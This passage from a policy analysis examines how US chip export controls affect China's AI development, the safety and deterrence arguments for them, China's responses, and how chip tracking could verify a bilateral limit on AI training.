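The gap looks different on other measures. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts it at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. But that figure comes from users' votes on chatbot answers. Kimi K3's weak hacking results suggest that Chinese models have narrowed the gap more in ordinary conversation than in some of the harder tasks that worry governments.

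The lag is only months, despite America's much greater computing power, because a shortage of compute tends to delay a model rather than prevent it. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every six months. A laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute could then match today's best model in a year. By then the leader would have a better model, but the follower would never be more than a year behind.

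Chinese developers can shorten the delay by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Copying a skill this way takes far less computing power than discovering how to produce it, and requires no imported chips. Distillation also makes the seven-month lag a poor measure of what Chinese laboratories could do by themselves. If American companies blocked it, the gap might widen without any change in the supply of chips.

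Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* regards distillation, smuggling and foreign cloud services as partial solutions to limited compute. It reports that China's leading model builders have repeatedly called this shortage a core constraint on competing with American developers. They may be exaggerating, since a shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind. But Moonshot and its competitors also have a reason to play the problem down, because they want investors to believe they can keep up.

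### What would have happened without the controls?

Any estimate of the controls' effect depends on a guess about what Chinese companies would have bought without them. If Chinese customers bought a fifth of Nvidia's chips in 2026, about their share of its revenue in 2022, they would get the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, five times Huawei's expected output. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $47 billion, nearly as much as Alibaba has promised to spend on cloud computing and AI over three years. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought less than that, but much more than they can get now.

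Huawei's position without the controls is even harder to guess. It could have kept using TSMC's factories and Korean memory, so its chips would have been better. But it would also have had to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers, many of whom buy its Ascend chips because they can't get anything else.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often people on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, "forked" a project, or made their own copy of it. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects in the five weeks before and after each of four American policies: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

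Weekly copying of language-model projects rose by about 14 copies per 100 projects among users the researchers classed as Chinese (0.143 per project), and by about one among those they classed as American (0.012 per project). They also found that Chinese research on making AI run with less computing power increased after the 2022 controls. They conclude that containment is associated with a more open and possibly more resilient Chinese AI ecosystem.

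The study's method of assigning nationality has a serious problem. It classifies GitHub users active up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and those active later as American. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so if the researchers didn't convert those times, a New Yorker who copied a project before lunch would count as Chinese, and so would most Europeans during working hours.

The timing of the rules also makes their effects harder to isolate. The week before the October 2022 rule overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when fewer people were at work, so some increase afterwards was likely even without the rule. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, which gave developers another reason to copy AI projects. Comparing language-model projects with others should remove some of the holiday effect, but not the effect of a popular new model.

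Chinese industrial policy, rather than the controls, is unlikely to explain the rise over five weeks, because a national plan doesn't usually change what programmers do in a particular week, but it is quite likely to explain the rise over several years. Jin and colleagues note that China was promoting open collaboration as early as 2015 and made open source part of its national digital strategy in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. Their evidence on research doesn't separate the two causes either, because they compare the number of papers in each country rather than the share devoted to efficiency. That number would also rise if Chinese scientists were simply publishing more about AI of every kind.

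The study therefore gives some reason to think the controls encouraged Chinese developers to use open models, but it can't show how much of China's open AI ecosystem the controls caused. It also doesn't measure whether Chinese models got better or worse as a result.

### What DeepSeek shows

Around the start of 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came close to the best American models. The company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had built such capable models with so few chips.

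DeepSeek's engineers improved efficiency by reducing the time lost to slow connections between H800 chips. If software can replace expensive hardware, a government that controls only the hardware will have less influence than it expected. DeepSeek also published its models, so other Chinese companies could build on them without repeating all the work.

DeepSeek succeeded with the H800, a powerful chip that the 2022 rule had allowed. That is better evidence that the rule was badly designed than that chips don't matter. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, because an American laboratory that adopts them can train an even larger model.

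DeepSeek's later experience suggests that the shortage still mattered. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still generated most of its models' output for users. This fits DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip ban.

Chinese chips have since become more useful for running models. Tao reports that developers can now run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips, without a long delay, would be much stronger evidence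 than V3 that the controls no longer constrain Chinese developers.

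## Do the controls calm the race or feed it?

If the controls have slowed China's best models by some months, their effect on the race depends on how the two governments respond. The US might use the extra time to make AI safer or to get further ahead, and China might accept the restrictions or work harder to escape them. People who study the controls disagree about how each government will respond, and some think the US would be better off selling China the chips.

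### Buying time for safety

The best-known case for the controls is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but not a hundred billion.

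That essay is about who gets ahead. Amodei suggested that AI could help build better AI and so turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which sounds like a reason to hurry. He has made the safety argument elsewhere. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that nothing would stop evenly matched rivals from racing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he proposed denying chips to autocracies for a few years so that democracies could spend some of that time building AI more carefully. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for a pause.

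Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimates that tighter controls and stopping the copying of American models could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments would be afraid to regulate. But in the paper's happier scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and American companies are still releasing far more capable models. Anthropic writes that this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, but it doesn't propose that anyone slow down.

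Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest example of a company using a lead for safety. On 7 April 2026 it withheld the model from the public, then gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a version with safeguards nine weeks later. The company could wait partly because no Chinese laboratory was about to release something similar. But it delayed only the release of a finished model and kept developing new ones.

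The government has shown less interest in using the lead this way. Trump cited the lead as his reason for postponing the AI order in May 2026, and in September he dismissed calls for a coordinated slowdown. Even people who helped create the lead tend to ask for a larger one. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 controls and later joined Anthropic, complained to senators that Biden had not acted decisively or quickly enough "to maintain and extend America's lead in AI" (Chhabra (2025)). No laboratory or government has publicly said that the chip controls allowed it to stop training a powerful model.

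Competition inside America helps to explain why. If OpenAI paused, it could lose customers to Google even if China were ten years behind. According to Quartz, Amodei's January essay argues that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, a lead over China will give American companies time for safety work only if a law makes them all slow down together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls chip controls and transparency laws "not enough" and asks for compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a dangerous model. Such a law would make the argument that export controls provide time for safety work much stronger.

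### Keeping dangerous AI scarce

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave a different reason for controlling chips in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They expect governments to deter one another. If one state came close to building superintelligence on its own, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with bombing the data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from trying to get there first, which is why the three oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

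Deterrence can work on governments, which have cities and data centres to lose, but is much less likely to work on terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Officials would know where each chip was and who owned it, and built-in features could confirm a chip's location or disable it if someone moved it without permission. The US and China would still be rivals, but would share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI from everybody else.

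Chip controls can stop a terrorist group from training its own powerful model, but they do little to stop it from using someone else's. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and anyone can download Kimi K3. The K3 hacking tests suggest the most dangerous skills are still scarce, but if freely available models catch up within a year, those skills won't stay scarce for much more than a year.

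In June 2026 the US government tried restricting the models themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander report that on 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control order limiting foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the version with safeguards, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing public access. By mid-July officials had lifted the limits on Fable but still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. This limits access to a capability more directly than chip controls do, but it works only on companies that obey American law.

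Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with the aim of a long lead. If China were two years behind with no prospect of catching up, it would have more reason to sabotage an American project than it does at seven months behind. A strike on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Controls meant to put China hopelessly behind could therefore undermine deterrence, though controls that kept chips from smugglers and terrorists would fit it well.

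### Provoking China

Critics, prominent among them the industry analyst Paul Triolo, think the controls confirm Beijing's suspicion that America wants to hold China down. In January 2025 Triolo and Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that an AI arms race between the two countries could have no winners. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, explains that each restriction can give the other side a stronger reason to stop depending on whatever it has lost, which makes the next restriction less effective.

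China has hit back, but some measures that people describe as retaliation for chip controls began earlier or were responses to something else.

| Date | What China did | What came before | Retaliation for chip controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Set up a national chip fund and the Made in China 2025 plan | No US controls on AI chips | No |
| August 2020 | Restricted exports of some AI technology | Trump's order against TikTok, three weeks earlier | No |
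| July 2023 | Required licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, days earlier | Probably |
| December 2024 | Banned most gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | US limits on memory and equipment, a day earlier | Yes |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier | No, mainly the tariffs |
| August–September 2025 | Told companies not to buy Nvidia chips | Washington allowed H20 sales again | No, this followed a loosening |
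| October 2025 | Announced wide controls on rare earths | US extension of the Entity List, ten days earlier | Partly |
| October 2026 | Proposed controls on 23 AI technologies | No new US chip rule that month | Unclear |

China dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and rare earths, much as the United States and its partners dominate the supply of advanced chips. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in chips and military electronics, and they need rare earths for the magnets in motors and missiles.

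The case that China's export controls of October 2025 were retaliation rests largely on timing. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* begins with the American extension of the Entity List on 29 September. China announced its controls on 9 October. According to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, they covered some goods made abroad that contained Chinese rare earths. This is much like the American foreign direct product rule, so Beijing seems to have learned from the controls it was protesting. But officials probably didn't draft such detailed rules in ten days, and it is more likely that they had them ready and chose that moment to use them.

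China's spending on its own chips also predates the controls. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Anthropic cites the early programmes to argue that China would have sought self-sufficiency anyway, which is very likely true. But the fund's second round was 47% larger than its first, its third was 69% larger than its second, and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products. The controls probably sped up an effort that was already under way.

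China's proposal of October 2026 is harder to interpret. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would forbid the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, important government work or critical infrastructure. The list has 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, and also covers biomedicine and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

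Calling it routine has some support, because Beijing has revised the same catalogue several times. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* dates the catalogue's first restrictions on AI technology to August 2020, two years before the American chip controls. In December 2023, two months after Washington tightened those controls, China shortened the catalogue from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). China would have been unlikely to shorten it then if it were set on answering each American restriction.

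The exemptions matter as much as the list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that:

- foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services;
- technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt;
- open-source exports would get simpler licensing, as would Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad.

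The commerce ministry said the proposal was partly meant to prevent misuse, including by AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* has a similar aim. But in April 2026 Chinese regulators had also blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and in July officials discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing is increasingly guarding its AI, although it still lets companies release a lot of it for free.

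The rule of 16 November 2026 on data centres abroad was a recent test of whether controls provoke China. The next day, China's commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, however, China extended the one-year suspension of its December 2024 minerals ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

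Beijing didn't retaliate at once, but it extended the pause for only two months, so it could still retaliate soon. It may have held back to protect its relationship with Trump. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thinks officials in Beijing blame the new rule on divisions within his administration. It is too early to tell whether China has decided to accept the rule.

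Even when China is clearly retaliating against the controls, it isn't necessarily racing to build AI. Its ban on gallium exports hurts American manufacturers but affects AI only indirectly, by increasing hostility. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if enmity grows proportionally less than the lead.

### Keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, argued that America should sell China good chips, though not its best. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write their programs with Nvidia's CUDA software, which doesn't run on Huawei's processors. Moving to Huawei therefore means rewriting code and retraining engineers. Huang and Sacks argued that Chinese companies will put off that work if they can buy Nvidia's chips, so Huawei will have fewer customers to learn from and the world's AI will keep running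 on American technology.

This reasoning led the Trump administration to allow H20 sales again in 2025. Phenomenal World reports that Huang personally lobbied Trump, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. Security experts, including officials from Trump's first administration, called the decision "a strategic misstep". In December Trump also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200.

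When Washington loosened its export controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that America would sell the Chinese enough that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so insulted that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World, which links their reaction to memories of the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

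The plan works only if China agrees to stay dependent, which is a deeper problem than Lutnick's choice of words. Within days of the H200 decision, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. The H20 ban of April 2025 had already shown Chinese companies that relied on Nvidia how suddenly their supply could stop. America can use dependence as leverage only if it can cut off the chips, and that possibility gives China a good reason not to become dependent.

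Chinese companies could also buy American chips while developing their own. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that getting the restricted chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. Anthropic had a reason to choose that quotation, since it wants to keep these chips from its Chinese competitors. The imported chips would provide computing power immediately. Sales of 300,000 H200s would add about a third as much computing power as Huawei's expected chip production in 2026.

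The argument is right about software. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training, and a complete ban would give them a stronger reason to switch. But selling chips to keep China dependent gives it more computing power now in return for influence that America may never be able to use.

### Bargaining with the controls

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to use the controls to get a better agreement later. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing won't accept real limits on AI while it thinks it can catch up, and that nobody could verify an agreement made now. He would hold talks only on safety while closing every loophole in the controls. He expects this to widen America's lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep its promises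 because it feared being caught.

McGuire points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and then signed two agreements within a year. The United States was far ahead in missiles at the time, so a weaker power can agree to limits with a stronger one. But those agreements only set up a hotline and limited nuclear tests. The first treaty to cap the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. China has long refused to join nuclear arms reductions, arguing that America and Russia have far more warheads and should cut first. Given this history, a wider gap in AI could make Beijing less willing to accept limits.

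MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, but they expect much less from the talks. Technical experts would share methods for testing models and preventing misuse, and the two sides wouldn't trade concessions. For example, America wouldn't offer better chips if China restricted its open-source models. Nor would it use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. Such an exchange could survive a dispute over chips, but it couldn't settle one, and it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

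The two governments have bargained with export controls, mostly over trade. Under the truce of November 2025, Washington paused its extension of the Entity List, and Beijing paused its new rare-earth rules and its older minerals ban. America kept its main limits on AI chips. Both sides could claim that pressure had worked, but Beijing had also learned that threatening to withhold minerals could get an American rule suspended. This counts against the view that more pressure will make China give way.

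The Shenzhen summit is better evidence that a new export control needn't wreck talks than that it improves them. Washington issued the November 2026 rule three days before the summit, and the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. By Bessent's account, the summit still produced a promise about military AI. The rule may have been meant as leverage, since the Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings. But the same report describes a Commerce Department scrambling to look tough after stories about smuggled chips, so the timing may owe more to the Megaspeed scandal than to diplomacy. Neither government has said the military promise was made in exchange for changing the rule, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that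 the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

### Using chips to check a promise

If the two countries agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Chips could help them check, because training the largest models takes so many. Suppose they agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. At 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need almost ten months to reach that limit, and 10,000 would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest data centres and mostly ignore the rest, provided that nobody linked many small sites together.

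Officials would first need a register of chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so officials could count the chips as they left the factory and record each sale. The location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act could then show whether the chips had stayed where their owners said they were.

A data centre with 100,000 chips might be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal which. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would give a record of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. An unreported training run would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the record. Inspectors wouldn't need to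 take the finished model away, but they would still see much that companies and armies prefer to keep secret.

The controls help such a scheme by getting governments and companies used to tracking chips, but they also make it harder in two ways. First, smugglers have hidden an unknown number of chips in China. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which together could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks. They would be hard to gather in one place, but an inspector would still have to find most of them before trusting the register. Second, the more chips China makes itself, the more an agreement would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

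Beijing would also have to trust the technology. In July 2025, while American legislators were calling for location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it had none. A tracking system that only Washington controlled would confirm the regulator's fear and give China no information about American data centres, which hold far more computing power than China's. Chinese inspectors would need to check chips in the United States to verify a limit on both countries, and no American export control provides for that.
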